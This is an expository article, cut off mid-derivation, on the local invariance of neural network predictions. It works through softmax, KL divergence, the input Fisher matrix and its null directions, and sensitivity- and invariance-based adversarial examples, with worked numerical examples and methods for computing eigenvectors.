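# Local invariance of neural network predictions: how the output distribution changes along directions around an input

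## Background: predictions, perturbations and kinds of invariance

A function is locally invariant at an input in a given direction if its output stays the same, or nearly so, when the input moves a short way in that direction. Trained neural networks are locally invariant in many directions. For instance, an image classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Around any photograph, a few directions of change shift those probabilities sharply, but most hardly affect them. Much of this insensitivity is desirable, since slightly dimming a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows. Some of it is a fault, because the object in a picture can change while the predicted probabilities barely change. Distinguishing the two requires some notation from probability, calculus and linear algebra.

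### From an image to a probability distribution

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. We can list these numbers as a vector x, which is a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. Two images are close together in this space when their pixel values differ only a little.

From x the network computes C raw scores, one for each class. These are the logits, f(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), …), and each can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total:

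pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Suppose a network gives the classes cat, dog and fox logits of 2, 1 and 0 for an input x. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These probabilities form the predictive distribution p(x), and the class with the highest probability, here cat, is the predicted label. Adding 5 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

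The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q over the same classes:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose a small change to the image raises the dog logit from 1 to 1.5. The probabilities become 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, and the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 0.025. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.027, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the strict sense. The two values are nearly equal for small changes but can differ a lot for large ones.

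### Steps, slopes and null spaces

A direction v is a unit vector with d entries. A perturbation t·v is a step of size t in that direction, which changes the image x to x + t·v. If v has a single nonzero entry, the step changes one colour value of one pixel. If every entry equals 1/√d, the step brightens the whole image evenly.

For a single logit fₖ, the gradient at x is the list of its d partial derivatives, that is, the rates at which fₖ rises as each input number rises on its own. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, and a very small step at right angles to it leaves fₖ almost unchanged. Stacking the gradients of all C logits as rows produces the Jacobian J(x), a matrix with C rows and d columns. It predicts the effect of a small step on all the logits at once:

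f(x + t·v) ≈ f(x) + t·J(x)v

The error of this approximation shrinks faster than t does. The rank of J(x) is the number of independent ways the logits can respond to a small step. The null space of J(x) is the set of vectors v with J(x)v = 0, and the approximation predicts no change in the logits along these vectors. By the rank-nullity theorem, the rank plus the dimension of the null space equals d.

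Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong (2019), in the textbook *Mathematics for Machine Learning*, work through a small map with four inputs and two outputs. With the outputs read as logits, it becomes a tiny classifier:

f₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃
f₂ = x₁ + x₄

The rows of its Jacobian J are (1, 2, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). J has rank 2, so its null space has 4 − 2 = 2 dimensions, spanned by (0, ½, 1, 0) and (−1, ½, 0, 1). A step along either vector changes neither logit. The direction (1, 0, 0, 0) lies outside the null space, and a step along it raises both logits by the same amount. The probabilities still do not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So three of the four dimensions have no effect on the predictive distribution. The fourth is the direction of the unit vector (0, 2, −1, −1)/√6. Starting from equal logits, a step of size 1 along it changes the probabilities from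 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.92 and 0.08.

The same unevenness appears in large networks. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, moved the internal representations of language and vision models by comparable distances and found substantially different changes in the predictions, so the length of a step does not reliably predict its effect.

For a photograph and a classifier with 1,000 classes, the Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Its rank cannot exceed 1,000, so its null space has at least 149,528 dimensions, and softmax can add one more because it ignores a common shift in the logits. On average, less than 0.7 percent of a random direction's squared length falls outside this subspace. These counts follow from the shape of the matrix alone and hold even for an untrained network, so the large number of insensitive directions is not something the network has learned. Training determines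 which directions they are and how unevenly the network responds along the rest.

Eigenvectors describe that unevenness. An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. For a symmetric matrix, as Deisenroth and colleagues explain, the eigenvalues are real and one can choose perpendicular eigenvectors that span the whole space. One of their examples is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which sends (a, b) to (a − b, b − a). It stretches (1, −1) by a factor of 2 and sends (1, 1) to zero. If a and b are changes in two logits, (1, 1), which has eigenvalue zero, is again the common shift. The input Fisher matrix F(x) gives the leading change in KL divergence for a small step from x. Its eigenvectors are directions around an image, and they can likewise be ordered from large eigenvalues to eigenvalue zero.

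### A definition of local invariance

In the strictest sense, a direction v is locally invariant at x if there is some radius r > 0 such that p(x + t·v) = p(x) for every step with |t| ≤ r. Experiments can seldom establish exact equality, so a practical definition allows a tolerance ε:

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + t·v)) ≤ ε for every |t| ≤ r

A claim that a network's prediction is locally invariant along a direction means little without both the tolerance ε and the step length r. If ε is large enough or r is small enough, a smooth network is invariant along every direction.

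An infinitesimal version of invariance requires only that the rate of change of p(x + t·v) be zero at t = 0. This holds exactly when all the entries of J(x)v are equal, whether or not they are zero. This version is the easiest to compute, but also the easiest to overinterpret, because a zero slope at x does not show how far the prediction stays roughly constant along v. Suppose a network's two logits along some direction are t² and 0. Both slopes are zero at t = 0, so the direction meets the infinitesimal condition, but the first probability rises from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0.5025 at t = 0.1 and 0.98 at t = 2.

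All three versions refer to one particular input x. This hardly matters for the toy classifier, because a linear map has the same Jacobian and the same invariant directions at every input. A network with nonlinear layers generally has a different Jacobian at each image, so a direction with no effect at one image may have a strong effect at another. The global null space, which contains the directions with no effect at any input, can be much smaller than the set of directions with no effect at a single input.

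### Four things that can stay the same

Researchers use the word "invariant" for several conditions that are easy to confuse. Below, x′ stands for a changed version of x, hᵢ(x) for the activations (the internal numbers) at layer i, and T for a transformation such as a rotation by 90 degrees.

| What stays the same | Condition |
|---|---|
| The predicted label | The largest entry of p(x′) belongs to the same class as the largest entry of p(x) |
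| The predictive distribution | p(x′) = p(x) |
| The internal representation at layer i | hᵢ(x′) = hᵢ(x) |
| The output under a named transformation | f(T(x)) = f(x) for every x |

An unchanged label is the weakest of the conditions that concern a single pair of inputs. Suppose a two-class classifier gives 0.95 to cat and 0.05 to dog, and a perturbation changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The label is still cat, but the KL divergence is 0.41, and a user who relied on the 95 percent now has much less reason to do so. Conversely, a change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 flips the label with a KL divergence of only 0.0008, about five hundred times smaller. Counting flipped labels and measuring changes in the distribution can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same perturbation.

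*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes these conditions through pre-images, the sets of all inputs that share a given result with x. It defines them for the activations at a layer, the logits and the label. These sets are nested. If two inputs produce the same activations at a layer, and everything after that layer depends only on those activations, then they also produce the same logits, and therefore the same probabilities and the same label. None of these implications holds in reverse. Two inputs given probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 for the same class have the same label but different distributions, and adding the same constant to every logit changes the logits but not the distribution. Two inputs can also differ at an early layer and reach the same logits because later layers remove the difference. Tanvir and Zhong make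 the related point that a paraphrase can preserve a sentence's meaning without keeping every coordinate of its representation fixed.

Inputs in the same pre-image can look different. Jacobsen and colleagues show a set of visibly different images to which one competitive classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, assigns identical probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

Symmetry under a named transformation is a different claim from local invariance. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) defines a network as invariant to a transformation T if, for every input x, applying T leaves the output unchanged. T is also not a single direction in the space of images. Rotating a picture of a cat and rotating a picture of a bus add quite different vectors to the two images, and a rotation by 90 degrees is usually a long step. Rotation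 by a tiny angle does define a direction at each image, and a network with perfect rotation symmetry would be locally invariant along it. But that direction would differ from one image to another, so even a symmetry that holds everywhere need not provide a single direction along which the network is locally invariant at every image.

Quiroga and colleagues also distinguish invariance from equivariance, in which the output changes predictably, f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) for some matching transformation T′. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. The distinction matters inside a network because a rotated image may produce a rotated or shifted pattern of activations at one layer while the final answer stays the same. Quiroga and colleagues point out that most earlier work measured only the final output, so it cannot show where in the network the invariance arises.

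### Two ways to be wrong

Whether a perturbation should change the prediction depends on a standard outside the network, called an oracle. An oracle is a function that assigns the true label to an input, and in practice it is usually a person looking at the picture. Jacobsen and colleagues call a perturbation semantic if it changes the oracle's label and nuisance if it does not.

A network is too sensitive when its prediction changes even though the true label stays the same. For example, noise too faint for a person to notice can change its prediction for a picture of a cat from "cat" to "dog".

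A network is too invariant when its prediction stays the same even though the true label has changed. For example, it might still predict 3 after someone redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5.

Adversarial examples are inputs constructed to expose such errors. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds. In both, the adversarial example is a changed input x′ within a distance ε of an input x that the network classifies correctly.

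- A sensitivity-based adversarial example is an x′ for which the network's label differs from its label for x. The definition rests on the assumption that no change of size ε or less alters the true label.
- An invariance-based adversarial example is an x′ for which the network's label is the same as for x while the oracle's label is different. The oracle must still be able to give x′ a proper label, which rules out images that have merely become unreadable.

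As an example of the second kind, Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change, though overly invariant models still classify it as a 3. Their definition is deliberately narrower than the earlier one by Jacobsen and colleagues, which sets no limit on the size of the change and applies to internal layers as well as the final label. If the definition covered only the final label, allowing changes of any size would make examples trivial to find. Given an image of an 8, any unmodified image of another digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count.

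Both definitions compare labels, so a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 does not count as a change under either. Both also describe a change from one input to another, so the type of error depends on the starting input. For example, people may read an image as a 5 while a network reads it as a 3. If an attacker made the image from a 5 that the network had classified correctly, the error is excess sensitivity, because the prediction changed although the digit people see did not. If the attacker made the same image from a correctly classified 3, the error is excess invariance, because the prediction stayed the same although the digit people see changed.

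## How a small step changes the predictive distribution

The output probabilities change gradually with the input, even though the predicted label changes abruptly, so we can describe them with calculus. The formula for the input Fisher matrix F(x) follows from the definitions of softmax and KL divergence, and its derivation shows most of what we can and cannot learn about invariance from the matrix.

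### From logit changes to KL divergence

Let δ = t·v be the step, and let Δₖ = fₖ(x + δ) − fₖ(x) be the resulting change in logit k. Softmax divides by the sum Z(x) = Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)), so ln pₖ(x) = fₖ(x) − ln Z(x), and therefore

ln[pₖ(x) / pₖ(x + δ)] = ln[Z(x + δ) / Z(x)] − Δₖ

The ratio of the two sums equals Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δⱼ), where p without an argument means p(x). KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over the classes, with weights pₖ. This gives a formula that is still exact:

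KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) = ln(Σₖ pₖ exp(Δₖ)) − Σₖ pₖΔₖ

In the earlier example with cat, dog and fox, only the dog logit changes, by 0.5. The first term is 0.147 and the second is 0.122, so their difference is again 0.025.

Now suppose that all the Δₖ are small. Replace exp(Δₖ) by 1 + Δₖ + Δₖ²/2, and then ln(1 + u) by u − u²/2. The terms of first order cancel, and the terms of second order leave

KL ≈ ½ [Σₖ pₖΔₖ² − (Σₖ pₖΔₖ)²]

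The expression in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes across classes, with each class weighted by its probability. In matrix form it is Δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δ, where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities and ppᵀ has the entry pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. For the dog logit, the approximation gives ½ × 0.185 × 0.25 = 0.023, slightly below the exact 0.025.

For a small step, the Jacobian supplies the logit changes, Δ ≈ J(x)δ. Substituting this gives the central formula:

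KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ, with F(x) = J(x)ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J(x)

KL divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so it has a minimum there and therefore no first-order term. Swapping the two distributions changes only the terms above second order, which is why the two KL values were so close in the cat, dog and fox example.

### The same matrix from the gradients of log p

Most authors define F differently, as an average over classes. The gradient of ln pₖ with respect to the input is

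∇ln pₖ = ∇fₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ = Jᵀ(eₖ − p)

where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The outer product of a vector g with itself is the matrix ggᵀ. Averaging the outer products of these gradients, with weights pₖ, gives

Σₖ pₖ ∇ln pₖ ∇ln pₖᵀ = Jᵀ[Σₖ pₖ(eₖ − p)(eₖ − p)ᵀ]J

Multiplying out the bracket gives Σₖ pₖeₖeₖᵀ − ppᵀ − ppᵀ + ppᵀ. The first term is diag(p), so the bracket equals diag(p) − ppᵀ and the average equals F. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, describe the result as the variance of the logit gradients. The network is deterministic, so the randomness in that variance comes only from the predicted class probabilities. The algebra is not specific to images, and Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, derive the same middle factor for a language model's distribution over the next token.

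In classical statistics, Fisher information measures how a distribution responds to changes in its parameters, which for a network would be the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input varies. This version has several names. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) calls it the local data matrix, and *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (Tron and Fioresi, 2024) calls it the data information matrix. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) uses the abbreviation iFIM. Grementieri and Fioresi print the KL formula without the factor ½, which matters when comparing numbers because it doubles every KL value, but it doesn't change the null directions.

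F is symmetric, so one can split any step into parts along its perpendicular eigenvectors. If aᵢ is the length of the part along eigenvector i and λᵢ is the eigenvalue, then, as Sengupta and Anastasio write it,

δᵀFδ = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ²

No eigenvalue is negative, because the quadratic form is a variance. To leading order, the step of a given length that changes the prediction most is along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so this is a natural direction for an attack. Steps along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero leave the prediction unchanged to this order.

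### Where the derivation needs smoothness

Sengupta and Anastasio state the KL formula for points where the predictive distribution is twice differentiable. Štorek and colleagues also require fixed support, meaning that no outcome's probability switches between zero and a positive value. Softmax always has fixed support because an exponential is never zero. Deriving the formula from logit changes relaxes the differentiability requirement, because the derivation uses only the approximation Δ ≈ Jδ. It is then enough for the logits to be differentiable once at x, although stronger assumptions give better control of the error.

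Zhang and colleagues show that if no third derivative of the KL divergence exceeds M in size, the error of the quadratic approximation is at most M·d^(3/2)·‖δ‖³/6, where d is the number of input values and ‖δ‖ is the length of the step. The error therefore shrinks faster than the quadratic term as the step gets smaller. The bound's numerical value is of little use, since d^(3/2) is about 58 million for a 224-by-224 colour image. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the error on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When no pixel value changed by more than 8/255 of its range, the errors for four classifiers were between 0.000027 and 0.0017. They consider this negligible after dividing by the largest eigenvalue of F. But a relative error requires dividing by the KL divergence, which along a typical direction can be far smaller than that eigenvalue.

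Many networks are not smooth everywhere. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns a number z into max(0, z), so its slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, and it has no derivative at z = 0. In a ReLU network, these kinks divide the input space into regions, and within each region the logits are exactly a linear function of the input plus a constant. The Jacobian is therefore constant within a region and generally jumps between regions.

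F may not exist at a kink. Consider a classifier with one input x and logits max(0, x) and 0. At x = 0 both probabilities are 0.5. A step of 0.1 to the left leaves them unchanged, but one to the right gives a KL divergence of 0.00125. No matrix can reproduce both results, because δᵀFδ is the same for δ and −δ. Setting the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes the computed F zero, which wrongly implies invariance on both sides.

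Tron and Fioresi prove that, for ReLU classifiers, the kinks and the points around which the rank of F varies form a set of measure zero. An input drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has probability zero of landing exactly on a kink. It may still lie very close to one, and a small F at x is then informative only for steps that stop before the kink.

### Why almost all directions are null

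The C gradients ∇ln pₖ are not independent. Their weighted sum is

Σₖ pₖ∇ln pₖ = Σₖ ∇pₖ = ∇(Σₖ pₖ) = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1 at every input. All the weights are positive, so each gradient is a combination of the others, and together the gradients span at most C − 1 dimensions. For any vector v, F·v is a combination of these same gradients. The rank of F is therefore at most C − 1. By the rank-nullity theorem, at least d − (C − 1) dimensions are null wherever F is defined.

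Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) give essentially this proof in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, using the gradients of the probabilities rather than of their logarithms. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) gives a geometric account, in which F measures lengths in the input space by how far the corresponding distributions move. Distributions over C classes form a set of C − 1 dimensions, since the last probability follows from the rest, so the prediction for an image can move in at most C − 1 independent ways, however many pixels the image has.

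Applying the bound to four common collections of images, whose input sizes and class counts Grementieri and Fioresi list, gives these minimum numbers of null dimensions:

| Dataset | Input numbers, d | Classes, C | Null dimensions, at least | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 10 | 775 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 10 | 3,063 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 100 | 2,973 | 96.8% |
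| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 1,000 | 149,529 | 99.3% |

Real networks can reach the bound. Tron and Fioresi trained classifiers on MNIST and computed the dimension of the gradients' span at 100 random points in the input space. The average was 9, which equals C − 1, with ReLU units and with two smooth alternatives. The bound is informative only when the input has more dimensions than there are classes. The rank also cannot exceed the input dimension d, so a network with more outputs than inputs may have no null direction.

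The ImageNet count includes one dimension beyond the null space of J, which comes from the common shift. A direction v that raises all C logits at the same nonzero rate is outside the null space of J. But the variance of these equal rates is vᵀFv, so vᵀFv = 0. Since F has no negative eigenvalues, it follows that Fv = 0.

Conversely, the weighted variance is zero only if all the slopes are equal, because every softmax probability is positive. A direction is therefore null for F exactly when no difference between two logits changes to first order. This condition does not depend on the values of the probabilities, so the null space would be the same at any level of confidence.

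### Two classes and a worked example

With two classes, the predictive distribution depends on a single number, the logit difference s = f₁ − f₂. The gradients of the log probabilities are ∇ln p₁ = p₂∇s and ∇ln p₂ = −p₁∇s. Averaging their outer products gives

F = (p₁p₂² + p₂p₁²)∇s∇sᵀ = p₁p₂∇s∇sᵀ

because p₁ + p₂ = 1. F has a single nonzero eigenvalue, p₁p₂‖∇s‖², provided that ∇s is not zero. Its eigenvector points along ∇s, and all d − 1 perpendicular dimensions are null. As Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out, ∇s is also perpendicular to the level set through x, the surface on which the probabilities keep their current values. The null directions are thus the tangents to that surface.

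A curved level set is needed to show what being tangent does and does not guarantee. Let the input have two numbers and let s = x₁x₂. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), which equals (1, 1) at the point (1, 1). There s = 1, so the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and their product is 0.197. Hence

F = 0.197 × [1 1; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The unit vector (1, 1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.393, and (1, −1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.

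Take a step of 0.1 along (1, 1)/√2. The quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of ½ × 0.393 × 0.01 = 0.00197. In fact s rises to (1 + 0.1/√2)² = 1.146, and the exact value is 0.00206. Along (1, −1)/√2 the formula predicts zero. The actual logit difference after a step t is

s = (1 + t/√2)(1 − t/√2) = 1 − t²/2

so for t = 0.1 it falls to 0.995. The exact KL divergence is 0.0000025, about 840 times smaller than along the sensitive direction, but not zero. The step follows the tangent, while the level set x₁x₂ = 1 bends away from it.

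| Step t | KL along (1, 1)/√2 | KL along (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00050 | 0.00000015 |
| 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0000025 |
| 0.2 | 0.0086 | 0.000039 |

Doubling the step size t multiplies the KL divergence by about 4 in the sensitive direction, where it grows as t², and by about 16 in the null direction, where it grows as t⁴.

The power of four follows from the variance formula. Along a null direction v of a network with smooth second derivatives, each logit changes by

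Δₖ = ct + ½hₖt² + smaller terms

where the slope c is the same for every class and hₖ is the curvature of logit k along v. The common part ct cancels in the variance, so the first logit differences are proportional to t². KL divergence squares them:

KL ≈ ½ Var(½hₖt²) = (t⁴/8) Var(hₖ)

with the variance again weighted by p. A term in t³ would have to combine a logit difference proportional to t with one proportional to t², and along a null direction there is no difference proportional to t. In the example the curvature of s is −1, and the formula gives 0.197 × t⁴/8, which is 0.0000025 at t = 0.1. If the curvatures of all logits happen to be equal too, the t⁴ term also disappears and growth starts at an even higher power.

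Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, every hₖ is zero, so a step along a null direction leaves the distribution exactly unchanged until it reaches a kink. After the kink the slopes may differ, and the KL divergence then starts to grow with the square of the distance beyond it.

### How confidence affects the matrix

The factor p₁p₂ in the two-class formula depends only on the network's confidence. It has a maximum of 0.25 when both classes have probability 0.5, and falls to about 0.001 when one class has probability 0.999. F can therefore be small either because the logits barely change with the input, or because the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that changes in the logits barely affect them. The table shows what happens when the logit difference falls by 0.5 from four starting points.

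| p₁ before | p₁ after | p₁p₂ before | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 90% | 84.5% | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.0099 | 0.0015 |
| 99.9% | 99.84% | 0.0010 | 0.00015 |

The logits move the same distance in all four rows, but the KL divergence in the last row is about 200 times smaller than in the first.

The effect is similar with more classes. When one class dominates and a single rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, Zhang and colleagues approximate the largest eigenvalue of F as e^(−g)‖∇g‖², where the margin g is the logit of the leading class minus that of the rival. Each extra unit of margin divides the eigenvalue by about 2.7 if the gradient stays the same. They also derive an upper bound that holds whatever the class probabilities are: the largest eigenvalue is at most 2·maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the squared largest stretching factor of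 J. The version in their main text omits the 2, but it is necessary. With two classes and logits s/2 and −s/2, the squared stretching factor is ‖∇s‖²/2, so the bound equals the true eigenvalue, p₁p₂‖∇s‖², with the 2 and is half that without it.

Confidence also makes null directions harder to count numerically. Because tiny numerical errors can change the rank of a matrix, Grementieri and Fioresi track the sum of the eigenvalues instead. If this sum falls below its starting value during training, they expect the rank to vary between inputs, because the network has settled on a prediction for some of them. Tron and Fioresi report that training samples lie, on average, close to points where the rank of F changes. Confident predictions on the training data probably explain part of this. As p approaches certainty, diag(p) − ppᵀ approaches the zero matrix and all the eigenvalues of F shrink, provided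 the Jacobian stays bounded, but in exact arithmetic the positive ones never reach zero. Counting every eigenvalue below some cutoff as zero would therefore give more null directions for a confident network, even if its logits respond as strongly as before.

Equal class probabilities do not guarantee sensitivity either. In the worked example, the probabilities are equal at the origin, where s = 0, but ∇s is also zero there, so F is zero. Along the diagonal from the origin, the nonzero eigenvalue peaks where p₁ is about 0.82, inside the class 1 region. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal reach a similar conclusion for the true class probabilities of data, which a well-trained classifier approximates. If two classes have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with equal spread, sensitivity peaks exactly on the boundary between them, but if one class is more spread out in every direction, the peak shifts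 into that class's region, usually only slightly.

### When a confident prediction is really invariant

A prediction is locally invariant if it changes by no more than the tolerance ε for every step up to the radius r, whatever the cause. If a network's confidence stays above 99.7 percent for all these steps, changes in the logits don't matter to someone who acts on its probabilities. This invariance counts even when softmax produces it, because the predictive distribution is the network's output. But a small F alone is not enough to infer it, because F doesn't measure how far from the input the network stays confident.

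The quadratic formula can be accurate for one classifier and far off for another with the same sensitivity at x. Suppose one classifier gives class 1 a probability of 99.9 percent, and its logit difference has a constant slope of 10 along v. Another gives class 1 a probability of 50 percent, and its slope is 0.632. In both cases vᵀFv is 0.1, so the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.05 for a step of length 1. When the step lowers the logit difference, the second classifier's probability for class 1 falls from 50 to 34.7 percent, and the KL divergence is 0.049, close to the prediction. The first classifier's probability falls from 99.9 to 4.3 percent, and the KL divergence is 3.1.

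A binary classifier that assigns 99.9 percent probability to one class has a logit margin of ln(999) = 6.9. If the margin falls by 10 per unit of distance, a step of 0.69 reduces it to zero. If it falls by 1 per unit, the same step leaves the probability at 99.8 percent. So a confident prediction counts as invariant over a radius r when its margin is large compared with the change in logit differences that steps of length r can cause. Checking this requires the logits or a direct test at the full step length.

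Measurements by Zhang and colleagues give reason for caution about their treatment of high confidence as the mark of a stable region. Among four classifiers on CIFAR-10, the convolutional network VGG16 had by far the smallest average top eigenvalue of F, 0.09, against 0.61 to 2.18 for the others. Yet an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 succeeded on 56 percent of its images. That was the lowest rate of the four, so the ranking was informative, but the small eigenvalue did not mean that small changes were harmless. The reciprocals of VGG16's top eigenvalues averaged about 98,000, so at least one image must have had a top eigenvalue of about 0.00001 or less. Whether extreme confidence or flat logits produced such values cannot be determined from the averages.

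Rescaling the logits can help separate the two causes. Dividing both logits of a two-class network by 10 leaves every predicted label the same but lowers a predicted probability of 99.9 percent to 66.6 percent. The gradient of s becomes ten times smaller, but the eigenvalue of F more than doubles because p₁p₂ rises from 0.001 to 0.22. Sensitivity that is low because of confidence can therefore increase even when no predicted label changes. The null directions of F stay the same because equal slopes are still equal after division by 10.

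## Measuring invariant directions in a trained network

For a 224-by-224 colour image, F(x) is a 150,528-by-150,528 matrix, which would take about 91 gigabytes to store in four-byte numbers. But there is no need to build it, because its rank is at most C − 1 and a much smaller matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

### All nonzero eigenvalues from C gradients

Sengupta and Anastasio and Zhang and colleagues both reduce the problem to a C-by-C matrix. Write gₖ for the gradient ∇ln pₖ(x). The procedure is:

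1. Run the network on x and keep the probabilities p.
2. Compute the C gradients gₖ by backpropagation, which finds the derivatives of one output with respect to every input in a single backward pass.
3. Multiply each gₖ by √pₖ and put the results side by side as the columns of a d-by-C matrix G.
4. Form the Gram matrix K = GᵀG, whose entries are the inner products of these columns.
5. Find the eigenvalues λᵢ and unit eigenvectors wᵢ of K.
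6. For each positive λᵢ, compute uᵢ = Gwᵢ/√λᵢ. This is a unit eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue.

The method works because F = GGᵀ. If Kw = λw, then F(Gw) = G(GᵀG)w = λGw. In the earlier two-class example with logit difference x₁x₂, the Gram matrix at (1, 1) is

K = [0.106 −0.174; −0.174 0.287]

Its eigenvalues are 0.393 and 0, the same as those of F.

The calculation takes C backward passes, about dC² multiplications to form K, and about C³ to find its eigenvectors. With 1,000 classes and a 224-by-224 colour image, G takes 0.6 gigabytes of memory. Using G instead of F saves more memory when there are few classes. For a greyscale X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and two classes, F would take 4.4 terabytes and G takes 8 megabytes.

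This procedure computes the sensitive directions but not the null ones. A null direction can be found by drawing a random vector z, subtracting its projection Σᵢ(uᵢᵀz)uᵢ onto the sensitive directions, and rescaling the remainder to length one. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so an eigenvalue of K smaller than about a ten-millionth of the largest can't be distinguished from rounding error.

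### Power iteration without stored gradients

If only the most sensitive direction matters, there is no need for all C gradients. Power iteration multiplies a vector by F again and again, which gradually turns it towards the top eigenvector. Each multiplication uses the factorisation Fv = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jv:

1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Compute the C slopes a = Jv. Automatic differentiation in forward mode gives this Jacobian-vector product in one pass, without building J.
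3. Set bₖ = pₖ(aₖ − Σⱼpⱼaⱼ).
4. Run one backward pass to get Jᵀb, which equals Fv.
5. Record vᵀFv as the current estimate of the top eigenvalue, rescale Fv to length one, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate settles.

Each iteration takes a small multiple of the compute of one run of the network, however many classes there are, and needs memory for only a few vectors. The number of iterations depends on the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues, λ₂/λ₁, because each iteration multiplies the component along the second eigenvector, relative to the component along the top one, by this ratio. If the ratio is 0.9, a hundredfold reduction takes 44 iterations. To find the top k eigenvectors, one iterates k vectors together and makes them perpendicular again after each iteration.

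Zhang and colleagues use a version of power iteration that multiplies by stored gradients, so it still requires C backward passes. They compared it with eigendecomposition of the small matrix and with random probing, which tries many random vectors z and keeps the largest value of zᵀKz/zᵀz. They ran the test on random matrices with d = 100,000, so the times do not include computing gradients.

| Classes, C | Eigendecomposition | Power iteration | Random probing |
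|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0136 | 0.2988 |
| 100 | 0.0070 | 0.0233 | 0.0265 |
| 1,000 | 0.2649 | 0.1964 | 0.1378 |
| 10,000 | 30.3 | 1.35 | 1.28 |

Random probing is reasonable on the C-by-C matrix but greatly underestimates the top eigenvalue in the full input space. Zhang and colleagues tried it there for the case where an outsider can query a network's probabilities but not its gradients. For ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections, the top eigenvalues computed from gradients averaged 5.95 on chest X-rays and 0.73 on CIFAR-100. Random directions gave 0.0056 and 0.0032, about 1,060 and 230 times too small. For a random unit vector v, the average of vᵀFv is the sum of F's eigenvalues divided by d. Random probing therefore measures typical sensitivity, and in high dimensions it almost never comes near the worst case.

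### When the outputs are a vocabulary

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so C is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, often tens or hundreds of thousands. One backward pass per token then takes a lot of computation. Power iteration with Jacobian-vector products still works, but it needs many passes to find many eigenvectors. Using only some of the tokens would reduce the computation.

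One option is to estimate F by sampling tokens. F is the average of gₖgₖᵀ with weights pₖ, so drawing m tokens from p and averaging their outer products gives an unbiased estimate of rank at most m. But the estimate can be poor when the model is confident. Suppose one token has probability 0.999 and another has the remaining 0.001. In 90 percent of cases, 100 draws all return the first token, and the estimated eigenvalue is about a thousand times too small. In the other cases, the second token appears and produces a large overestimate, which balances the underestimates on average.

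The other option is to keep only the most probable tokens. Let S be the kept set, with total probability q, and T the dropped set. By the law of total variance,

F = qF_S + (1 − q)F_T + q(1 − q)(m_S − m_T)(m_S − m_T)ᵀ

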